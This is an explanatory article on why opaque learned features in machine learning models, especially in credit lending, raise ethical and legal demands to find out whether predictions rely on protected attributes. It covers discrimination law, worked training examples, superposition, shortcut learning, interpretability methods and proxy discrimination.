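# Why opaque learned features in machine learning models create ethical and legal demands for understanding their predictions

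## What is the argument from opaque models to a duty to understand them?

A machine learning model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction, even with full access to it. Opacity becomes an ethical and legal problem when institutions use predictions to decide how to treat people. The model may rely on race, sex or another characteristic that law or ethics forbids using, without anyone intending this or being able to see it. Many of the best-documented cases come from lending, and the same worry arises in healthcare and defence. Many people conclude that those responsible for such decisions must be able to find out what the model relied on.

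In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. When he asked why, the company first replied that its decision needed no justification, and then that it had used a rating from an outside scoring service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The man had no record of missed payments, so the service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and nobody had looked at his income. The service gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were in that group, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.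 In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and attached a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

The Ombudsman could establish all this because the scoring system was a table of points that a person could read. If the score had come from a model trained on hundreds of variables, the lender, the scoring service and its engineers might all have been unable to answer the man's question.

### Models, training and learned features

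A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in facts about a case, called input variables, and returns a prediction. A lending model, for example, might take in an applicant's income, savings and postcode and return the probability that the applicant will repay. According to *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022), an article from Stanford's business school, credit scores and loan decisions often draw on a few dozen input variables, whereas a machine learning model might use more than 600.

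Training sets the parameters. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the procedure for loans: the lender gives the system the details of each past loan and tests its classification against what actually happened. To do this by computer, developers choose a training objective, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that number small. A usual choice for *n* past loans is

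L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that borrower *i* repays, and yᵢ is 1 if the borrower did repay and 0 if not. Suppose a borrower defaulted after the model had put the chance of repayment at 90%. That loan adds a penalty of about 2.3 to the sum. A more cautious prediction of 60% would have added about 0.9. The formula has no term for whether a person could follow the calculation, and none for whether the predictions depend on the borrower's sex.

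Between the inputs and the prediction, the model computes intermediate quantities. In an older style of credit scoring an analyst chose these, for example by dividing salary by debt. With machine learning no human dictates how the facts are combined, as DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, points out. The programmer fixes which kinds of combination are possible, and the machine searches among them for one that performs well. A learned feature is a quantity that the model computes because computing it improved performance in training. It might turn out to be the ratio of salary to debt. It might also be a weighted mixture of two hundred variables for which nobody has a name. (Much of the literature uses "feature" for the input variables as well, which blurs the difference between what a lender feeds in and what the model makes of it.)

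### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. The legal lists vary by jurisdiction. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. Finnish law also protects language, which is why the applicant's mother tongue counted in his favour. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that, for goods and services, European Union directives protect only racial or ethnic origin and sex.

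US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), an examination manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, gives the example of a lender that offered a credit card with a limit of $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to those over 30. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The manual long illustrated this with a lender that made no home loans below $60,000, which disproportionately excluded minority applicants because of their incomes or the house prices where they lived. The disparity alone did not prove a violation. The lender could defend the policy as a business necessity, but it might still lose if another policy would have served the same purpose with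 less discriminatory effect.

Disparate impact has lost much of its official backing in American credit regulation. Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* reports that two bank regulators dropped it in 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed it from examinations in July, and the FDIC removed it from its manual in August. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule had an effective date of 21 July 2026. However, the Supreme Court has recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, so disparate impact still applies to mortgage lending.

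The European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

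The match with the American terms is only rough. According to Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, while direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases. Under the FDIC's manual, however, disparate treatment requires no proof of prejudice or conscious intention to discriminate beyond the difference in treatment itself. The disagreement matters for trained models because their developers may not have intended to discriminate.

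### The argument in five steps

DeDeo comes close to stating the whole argument. High-performing algorithms may not reveal which facts in a mortgage applicant's file led to a refusal, he writes, and people who follow their recommendations may therefore judge others by race, sex or class without knowing it. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Training rewards a model for its performance and for nothing else.
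2. The features that a model learns in this way may be ones that people cannot follow.
3. Such features may carry protected attributes, and the predictions may rely on them.
4. In some decisions, reliance on a protected attribute is impermissible.
5. Therefore, whoever answers for such a decision must be able to find out what the model relied on.

Premise 1 is technical, and anyone who can read the training objective can check it. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) gives a more guarded version, in which a lender wants few defaults and no discrimination by race or neighbourhood, but machine learning techniques "mostly" optimise the default rate alone. If a developer adds a penalty for unequal treatment or complexity, the premise is false of that model. The premise would also no longer support the argument if optimising for performance happened to lead models to features that people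 can understand.

Premise 2 is partly a technical claim and partly an empirical claim about what people can follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of ignorance. In prediction opacity, nobody knows which real-world patterns the trained function has picked up. In learning opacity, nobody understands how training arrived at that function, and this can be true even of designers with full access to the process. Trade secrecy is a different problem, because a company's own staff may be able to read the formula it withholds, and a court could order the company to disclose it. A method that let people reliably follow any trained model would refute premise 2. A single lender could more easily avoid opacity by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

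Premise 3 is about particular models, and it may be true of some and false of others. It combines a claim about encoding with a claim about reliance. A model encodes an attribute, such as sex, if its internal state contains information about that attribute, whether or not the information affects the prediction. A model relies on an attribute if its prediction changes because of the attribute or a proxy for it, which is a variable or learned feature that carries information about the attribute and can stand in for it. Weerts and Binns (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, draw a similar distinction for EU law between a proxy's capacity to stand in for a protected characteristic and its actual use, and they require both before a decision counts as direct discrimination. Evidence that a model's predictions rely on neither the attribute nor any proxy would refute the premise for that model,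 but not the general claim that reliance can happen. Because the general claim is only about what can happen, the argument can establish a need to check for reliance but not that a given lender discriminates.

Premise 4 can be read as a moral claim or a legal one, and one reading can be true where the other is false. Many people would object to a lender that scored applicants by social background, yet EU directives do not forbid it. The law can also treat attributes differently within a single decision. Finland's financial regulator reported in a notice to banks (FIN-FSA, 2020) that the tribunal in the Svea Ekonomi case held the use of gender to be prohibited without exception, but thought that using age might be acceptable, mainly for young people. DeDeo describes a case where using a protected attribute seems to help everyone. If two groups of transplant candidates are prone to different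 complications, doctors who know a patient's group can pick the best candidates from each. A statute or judgment that permits using an attribute in a decision refutes the legal reading for that decision, and an argument that using it wrongs nobody refutes the moral reading.

The conclusion, step 5, does not follow from premises 1 to 4 alone. It also needs the principle that people who answer for a decision must be able to tell whether it broke the rules that bind them. FIN-FSA's notice supplies part of this principle, since it holds banks responsible for the legality of their credit decisions even when they buy the score from another company. An opponent could accept all four premises and still reject the principle, perhaps because they think a lender does enough by comparing approval rates between groups.

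The conclusion is also more modest than the word "understanding" suggests. Finding out whether a model relied on sex is a narrower task than following its entire calculation. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, imagines a still broader demand, in which stakeholders want the decision-maker to grasp the concepts of a loan and of repayment. He argues that no interpretation technique could enable a model of this kind to meet that demand.

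### Four audiences for an explanation

A person affected by a decision wants to know why it went against them and whether it was wrong, so they need an explanation of their own case that is in plain words and specific enough to dispute. People often already have a view about which attributes should matter, and *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) argues that an explanation naming the attributes used equips them to challenge a questionable decision. The EU's highest court took a similar position in 2025, after an Austrian telephone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. However, a refused applicant who learns only the reasons for their own refusal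 cannot see how the model treated anyone else, and identifying discrimination requires that comparison.

A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or doctor, has to decide whether to act on a prediction. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor using a tool that assesses patients' risk, who wants an overview of the system when starting to use it and the reasoning behind a particular assessment when treating that patient. How detailed an explanation should be also depends on the time available. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) notes that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan procedure allows time for a fuller one.

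Regulators and courts may ask about one refusal, but they also have to judge whether a model relies on a protected attribute across all its applicants. Guidotti and colleagues call understanding the reasons for one decision local interpretability, and understanding a model's whole logic global interpretability. A court also needs evidence that can withstand challenge. Under Directive 2000/43/EC, once a claimant establishes facts from which the court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. A lender that cannot find out what its model relied on may struggle to prove this.

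Developers look for faults they can repair. If an image classifier labels a picture "cat" only because of an armchair in the background, to use DeDeo's example, its developer needs to trace the label to the armchair. A numerical, layer-by-layer explanation helps with this but would be useless to most loan applicants. In practice, at least in the early years, explanations served developers first. Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that explanations of single predictions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release, and seldom to the people affected.

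*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes these audiences' interests in an explanation as partly competing. In lending, for example, a refused applicant may use the explanation against the company that wrote it.

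## Why do models trained for performance learn features people cannot follow?

Most research on features that people cannot follow concerns neural networks, which are built from many simple units that each combine some numbers and pass the result on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A very small network is enough to show how this happens.

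### One step of training

Suppose a lender trains a network on three input variables: an applicant's income, the default rate in their postcode, and the number of months they have lived at their address. To make these comparable, the lender expresses each one in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the average applicant. Between the inputs and the prediction are hidden units, which compute the network's learned features. Partway through training, one of them might compute

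h = max(0, 0.5 × income + 0.8 × postcode default rate − 0.6 × months at address)

The numbers 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6 are weights, parameters that training adjusts. The "max" turns any negative result into zero. The unit gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.1 for a borrower who earns one standard deviation more than average, lives in an average postcode, and has been at their address for one standard deviation less than average.

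Training repeats four operations:

1. The network makes a prediction. If this were its only hidden unit, the probability of repayment might be p = 1/(1 + e^−(2 − h)), which is 71% for this borrower.
2. The algorithm computes the loss, which is another name for the training objective. The borrower in fact defaulted, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.71), or about 1.24.
3. The algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For the weight on input xⱼ, calculus gives (p − y) × (−1) × xⱼ. Here y is 0 because the borrower defaulted, and the −1 is there because a higher h lowers the predicted chance of repayment. The gradient is −0.71 for the income weight, 0 for the postcode weight and +0.71 for the months weight.
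4. The algorithm updates the weights by moving each one a small distance against its gradient. With a step of one tenth, the income weight rises from 0.5 to 0.57, the months weight falls from −0.6 to −0.67, and the postcode weight stays where it was.

After this update, the network gives the same borrower a 68% chance of repaying, and the loss falls to 1.14. A real training run does this for every weight in the network, over many loans. The gradient depends on the prediction, the outcome, the inputs and the other weights, but not on whether the new mixture of income, postcode and months is any closer to something a loan officer could name.

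A network whose individual units are easy to interpret can have exactly the same loss as one whose units are not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some layers one could apply a random linear transformation to all the internal values and reverse it in the weights that follow. The predictions would stay the same, but each number inside the network would stand for something different. Other layers apply a function such as "max" to each unit separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with single units, though Elhage and colleagues stress that this alignment is not guaranteed.

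### What the hidden unit measures

Before the update, the borrower above scored 1.1 on the hidden unit. Another applicant earns one standard deviation less than average, lives in a postcode where the default rate is two standard deviations above average, and has been at the address for an average time. This applicant also scores 1.1 (−0.5 + 1.6 − 0). Any later part of the network that uses only this unit therefore cannot distinguish a well-paid person who has just moved from a poorly paid person in a postcode with many defaults. "Financial instability" would be a poor name for what they share, because a pay rise would increase the score. At this point in training, the unit's mixture of inputs helps predict repayment but corresponds to no concept that people use.

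Anyone can do the arithmetic for one unit, but a full network is much harder to follow. *Making AI Intelligible* describes a hypothetical bank that agrees to show Lucie, a refused applicant, everything about the network that scored her. The network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and it takes her file as a list of about 100,000 numbers. Lucie points to a unit in the middle, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole produces an assessment. She then asks whether the cause was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the input, but it cannot say how the network weighed them.

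### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, the people looking at it may lack the expertise to read it, or the scale and form of the calculation may prevent even an expert with full access from following it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's list and argue that secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to machine learning. A human loan officer, for example, can also refuse to give reasons. The network at Lucie's bank is opaque for the third reason, since the bank hides nothing and expert help would not have answered her question.

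Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot make sense of them by inspection. To understand a model, they argue, a person must at least be able to simulate it, or work out in their head what output a given input produces. This is easiest when there are few variables, each one always pushes the output in the same direction, and small changes in the input never make the output jump. The hidden unit above meets all these conditions. A network of 1,280 such units usually does not, because each unit outputs zero for a different set of applicants, so a higher income might help one applicant and hurt another.

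A model can also be simple and still make no sense to anyone. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, and they borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers use the fruit people eat for breakfast to decide which shoes to advertise to them. The rule would be simple, but nobody could explain why it holds. Selbst and Barocas doubt that insisting on causes instead of correlations would solve the problem, as some critics think, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as complex and surprising.

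This distinction matters for the conclusion that a lender must be able to find out what its model relied on. An inscrutable model prevents this. With a nonintuitive model, the lender may know exactly what the model relied on and still be unable to judge whether that was a fair basis for refusing someone.

Selbst and Barocas also give a reason to think that premise 2, the claim that learned features may be ones people cannot follow, matters less in lending than elsewhere. They wrote in 2018 that most methods used to allocate credit work with features that experts have handcrafted, such as length of employment. This is a good objection for a model that adds up points for each variable, but it is weaker for a neural network, which can still mix handcrafted inputs. The hidden unit combined income, postcode default rate and months at address, all of them handcrafted, into a feature that has no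 name.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, which has nothing to do with hidden layers despite its name, even the best experts could not know. Müller, who is concerned with privacy, argues that nobody can list everything a dataset might reveal, because someone may later combine it with other data or analyse it with a new method. Analysts have repeatedly found ways to identify people in databases that others had released as safe.

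If Müller is right about deep opacity, a lender has reason to expect its data to contain information about protected attributes such as religion. It could never certify that the data contain no trace of its customers' religion, because a method not yet invented might find one. The lender may still be able to discover whether its model relies on religion, because a trained model is one fixed function that the lender can examine and test.

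### Patterns that people cannot see

By the late 2010s, researchers knew that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that these changes alter real patterns that help classify ordinary photographs but that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as quirks of the mathematics or of limited training data.

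"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With a correct label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the images can destroy or reverse that agreement. In this framework, ordinary training favours features only for being useful, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

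To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the image very slightly until a normally trained classifier assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% of them right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained classifier and about 10% for guessing.

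Some visible clue could have slipped through along with the invisible ones, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The visible features in the training images now consistently matched the wrong class, and relying on them would have made the classifier worse on ordinary photographs. It still classified 43.7% of those photographs correctly. This is strong evidence that a network can classify using patterns that people do not see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models use such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

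Later work suggests that conclusion is too broad. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features are entangled with features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an explanation could at least point to the right part of the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. If they were, one would expect a model to learn good general representations from them alone, and Ilyas and colleagues had extracted theirs only from models trained on labelled images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

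The result of the relabelling experiment stands despite these objections, but how far it applies to lending is less clear. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so it can contain faint patterns that people miss. A loan file with three variables has very little room for such patterns, and a file with hundreds of variables is somewhere in between.

### Shortcuts that people would recognise

Models can also learn features that are easy to understand but that nobody intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and, as a demonstration, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers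 broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on different data. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could all have separated the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures showed which rule the researchers intended. Their best-known medical case is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

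Geirhos and colleagues trace the problem partly to training. Nothing requires a standard network's intermediate representations to be interpretable, and the usual loss for classification encourages the network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data often doesn't help, because large datasets also have systematic biases. Changing the network's design sometimes helps. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have taken the shortcut in the stars and moons example.

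These cases support the argument differently from the experiment with relabelled photographs, because they involve features that anyone can understand once somebody points them out, such as a metal token or the corner of a picture. The developers missed these features because they tested their models on data from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut worked. Such shortcuts may be the more common danger for a lender worried about discrimination, but there is also more hope of catching them, since a better test can expose a shortcut even when nobody can read the network.

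### More features than units

Single units are also hard to interpret because a network can often lower its loss by tracking more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues called this superposition and trained very small networks to study how it happens.

Two hidden units give two numbers, which can be drawn as a point in a plane. Each feature is then a direction in that plane. Two features fit perfectly at right angles. Three can fit if they are spread evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

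A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the current point with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Features at right angles have a dot product of zero, so they do not interfere with one another. Here every pair has a dot product of −1/2 (for B and C, 1/4 − 3/4).

If an applicant has only feature A, the point is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −1/2 for each of B and C. A "max" step turns the negative readings into zero, so the next layer gets the right answer. If the applicant has both A and B, the point is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings for A and B are only 1/2 each. If the applicant has all three, the directions cancel to give (0, 0), and the information is lost.

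The arrangement therefore helps only when the features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If each of three features independently occurs in one applicant in twenty, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases. If each occurs in half of all applicants, two or more coincide in half of cases. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

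This will confuse an analyst who looks at one unit at a time. In the example with three features, the first unit reads −1/2 whether an applicant has only B or only C. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one unit in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and this need not mean that training failed. Real networks can pack in far more features than a plane can, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Still, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their findings would carry over to real networks.

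According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. By this reasoning, a feature in a credit network that tracked a small minority of applicants would be harder to isolate than one that tracked income.

### How much can researchers read?

If features are directions and not units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the internal values of the first from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Barez and colleagues give its standard training objective as the average of

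‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *h* is the list of internal values at some point in the original network, *z* records how strongly each dictionary feature is active, and D(z) is the reconstruction of *h*. The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so minimising it drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty favours simplicity, but it shapes only the second network and leaves the original unchanged. It also doesn't establish what the features mean, so a person or an automated tool still has to infer the concept each one stands for from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

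By the middle of 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders on language models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues catalogue known faults in the dictionaries of features that these autoencoders learn. Some features are duplicates, and training again from a different random start can give different features. A general feature may also fail to activate because a more specific one activates instead. In a credit model, a feature labelled "missed payments" might stay at zero for missed mortgage payments, which have their own feature. An auditor who trusted the label would then wrongly conclude that the model had detected no missed payments.

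A dictionary of features does not show how a model gets from one feature to the next. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a language model with a stand-in made of sparse features and maps how those features affect one another and the output. Barez and colleagues report that this kind of stand-in can follow features across layers, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot, but that it needs much more computation. The map describes the stand-in, so it is good evidence about the original model only where the two compute the same thing in the same way.

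Researchers have since tried to get descriptions of internal values in plain language, often by training a copy of the model to explain the original. The results have been mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models sometimes noticed a concept that researchers had artificially inserted into their internal values. In other work that year, Song and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting a setting that controls the randomness of their own output than at predicting it for other models. Karvonen and colleagues found that investigators with tools that read internal values were no better at predicting what a model would do in changed circumstances than investigators who had only transcripts of its behaviour. That is discouraging for a lender, who often needs to answer questions of this kind, such as whether a decision would have been different if the applicant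 had been a man.

It is hard to put one number on how much of a model these methods leave unexplained, because the usual scores measure different things. One measures the error in rebuilding the model's internal values, and another measures how much of the model's performance survives when the rebuilt values replace the real ones. A dictionary could do well on both while containing thousands of features that nobody has managed to interpret, so neither score measures how much of the model people understand. Barez and colleagues still count incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

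The best reply to premise 2 is that many learned features match human concepts. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that later layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers found units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation, although nobody had trained the networks to do so. In some models of word meaning, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Human concepts often mark real regularities in the world, so it is not surprising that models trained to predict sometimes learn the same ones.

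These findings refute the claim that learned features in general are alien to people, but the same literature supports Premise 2, which is only that some of them may be. Elhage and colleagues say that units with a clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They also decline to define a feature as something people understand, because a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet has a concept for. A lender needs more than a few readable features, because even if an auditor can name nine of the ten features behind a loan refusal, the tenth could still encode the applicant's sex.

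A lender's network would be far smaller than the language models in most of this research, so it might be easier to interpret. But what an auditor learned about the features in one bank's network might not hold for another bank's. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that separately trained models develop similar patterns of computation, but much less for the idea that their internal representations converge.

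## How can a lending model rely on a protected attribute it was never given?

Premise 3, the claim that predictions may rely on a protected attribute such as race or sex, can be true of a model that never received the attribute, because other variables can carry the same information. The most obvious way to prevent this reliance is to delete the attribute's column from the data before training, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Deleting the column guarantees only that two applicants who match on every remaining variable get the same prediction.

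### Two postcodes

Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past applications, half from group A and half from group B. Its loan officers approved 70% of A and 40% of B. Postcode 1 is home to 80% of B and 20% of A, and the rest live in postcode 2. Within each group, the officers approved the same share in both postcodes. The lender deletes the group labels and trains a model to predict approval from postcode alone.

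| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Past approvals | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 200 | 800 | 140 + 320 = 460 | 46% |
| Postcode 2 | 800 | 200 | 560 + 80 = 640 | 64% |

If the lender approves everyone whose predicted rate is above 50%, it approves all of postcode 2 and nobody in postcode 1. That means it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap was 30 points when loan officers made the decisions.

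The cut-off causes this growth. The average prediction is 60.4% for A and 49.6% for B, a gap of 10.8 points, because postcode is an imperfect guide to group. The cut-off turns a modest difference in predictions into certain approval for one postcode and certain refusal for the other. With a cut-off of 45%, the lender would approve everyone and the gap in approval rates would disappear.

Deleting the group narrowed the gap in approvals between A and B. A model that had it would have learned approval rates of 70% for A and 40% for B, and the same cut-off would have approved all of A and none of B. Deletion also changed which individuals are refused. The model refuses all 200 applicants from A in postcode 1, although the loan officers had approved 140 of them, and it approves all 200 applicants from B in postcode 2, although the officers had refused 120 of them.

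In this example the lender could delete the postcode as well, but the model would have nothing left to learn from. A real file may have hundreds of variables, many of which may carry some information about the group. Someone who guesses an applicant's group from the postcode alone is right 80% of the time. With three equally accurate clues, independent of one another within each group, going with the majority is right about 90% of the time, and with five, 94%. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) warn in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that systems with many legitimate-looking variables can often find surprisingly accurate substitutes for a protected attribute.

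A lender that checks its input variables one at a time might miss such a substitute. A hidden unit that combines income, postcode default rate and months at address, like the one in the previous section, could predict an applicant's group better than any of the three alone.

### Where the deleted attribute's influence goes

Grabowicz and colleagues show the same effect in a formula for the interest rate on a loan. Let x₁ be the applicant's salary relative to the average, x₂ a score for the wealth of the neighbourhood, and z a number for race, positive for White applicants and negative for others. A fair clerk charges

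y = β₀ − x₁

where β₀ is a fixed base rate. A clerk who discriminates charges

y = β₀ − x₁ − z

Neither clerk looks at the neighbourhood. A lender then trains a linear model on the second clerk's decisions, choosing the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. If the data include race, the model recovers the clerk's rule exactly. If the lender deletes race first, the model becomes

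y = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

where *r* is the correlation between neighbourhood and race. The neighbourhood had no weight in the clerk's rule, and now it has one.

To see why, split z into the part that x₂ can predict and the part that it cannot. If the two variables have the same spread, and salary is unrelated to either, the best linear guess of z from x₂ is r·x₂. Training puts this guess where z used to be, because doing so reduces the error. The rest of z looks like random noise to the model. (If the spreads differ, *r* has to be multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of z to that of x₂.)

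The two postcodes fit this formula. If we score group A and postcode 2 as +1, and group B and postcode 1 as −1, the correlation between group and postcode is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a base rate of 6%, the discriminating clerk charges applicants on an average salary 5% in group A and 7% in group B. The model charges applicants on the same salary 5.4% in postcode 2 and 6.6% in postcode 1, so group A pays 5.64% on average and group B pays 6.36%. The model therefore reproduces about a third of the clerk's two-point gap. No cut-off magnifies the gap here, because an interest rate can take any value.

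Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination and compare it to redlining, in which banks denied loans to racial groups based on where they lived. A prejudiced clerk who cannot see race in online applications might deliberately use neighbourhood instead, while the training algorithm arrives at the same rule just by reducing its error.

Their remedy is to include the attribute during training, so that it gets its own weight, and then remove its influence while preserving the influence of everything else. In the linear example, averaging the full model's prediction over all values of z gives β₀ − x₁, the fair clerk's rule. A lender may therefore need data on its applicants' race to build a model that does not use race.

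### Encoding and reliance

The argument for a duty to understand models concerns reliance, but much of the evidence that people offer for it concerns encoding. The two can be defined precisely. Write Z for the protected attribute, X for the input variables, H for the internal state that the model computes from them, and f(X) for its prediction. The model encodes Z if knowing the internal state changes the odds of belonging to a group:

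P(Z = z | H = h) ≠ P(Z = z) for some state h that occurs

To show this, an auditor needs access to the lending model's internal state and a sample of people whose group is known. The auditor trains a second model to predict the group from the internal state, then checks whether its predictions beat the base rate for people who were not in its training data. In the postcode example, the predictions would be right 80% of the time, against a base rate of 50%.

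For a model that receives the attribute directly, reliance means that

f(x, z) ≠ f(x, z′) for some x

so that two people who differ only in the attribute get different predictions. Grabowicz and colleagues express the absence of disparate treatment as the corresponding equality. A model that never receives Z passes this test automatically, however much it uses postcode. The test therefore has to cover proxies. Split the inputs into a proxy P and the remaining variables W. The model relies on the proxy if

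f(w, p) ≠ f(w, p′) for some w

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a proxy by changing the proxy, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. Moving an applicant from postcode 1 to postcode 2 raises the prediction from 46% to 64%, which shows that the model relies on postcode. The test is harder when the proxy is a learned feature spread over many inputs, because no single entry in the applicant's file corresponds to it.

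A model can encode an attribute without relying on it. If a hidden unit tracks postcode but every weight leading out of it is zero, an auditor could recover the applicant's group from the unit even though it has no effect on any decision. Finding that a model encodes race is a reason to test whether it relies on race, but doesn't prove that it does.

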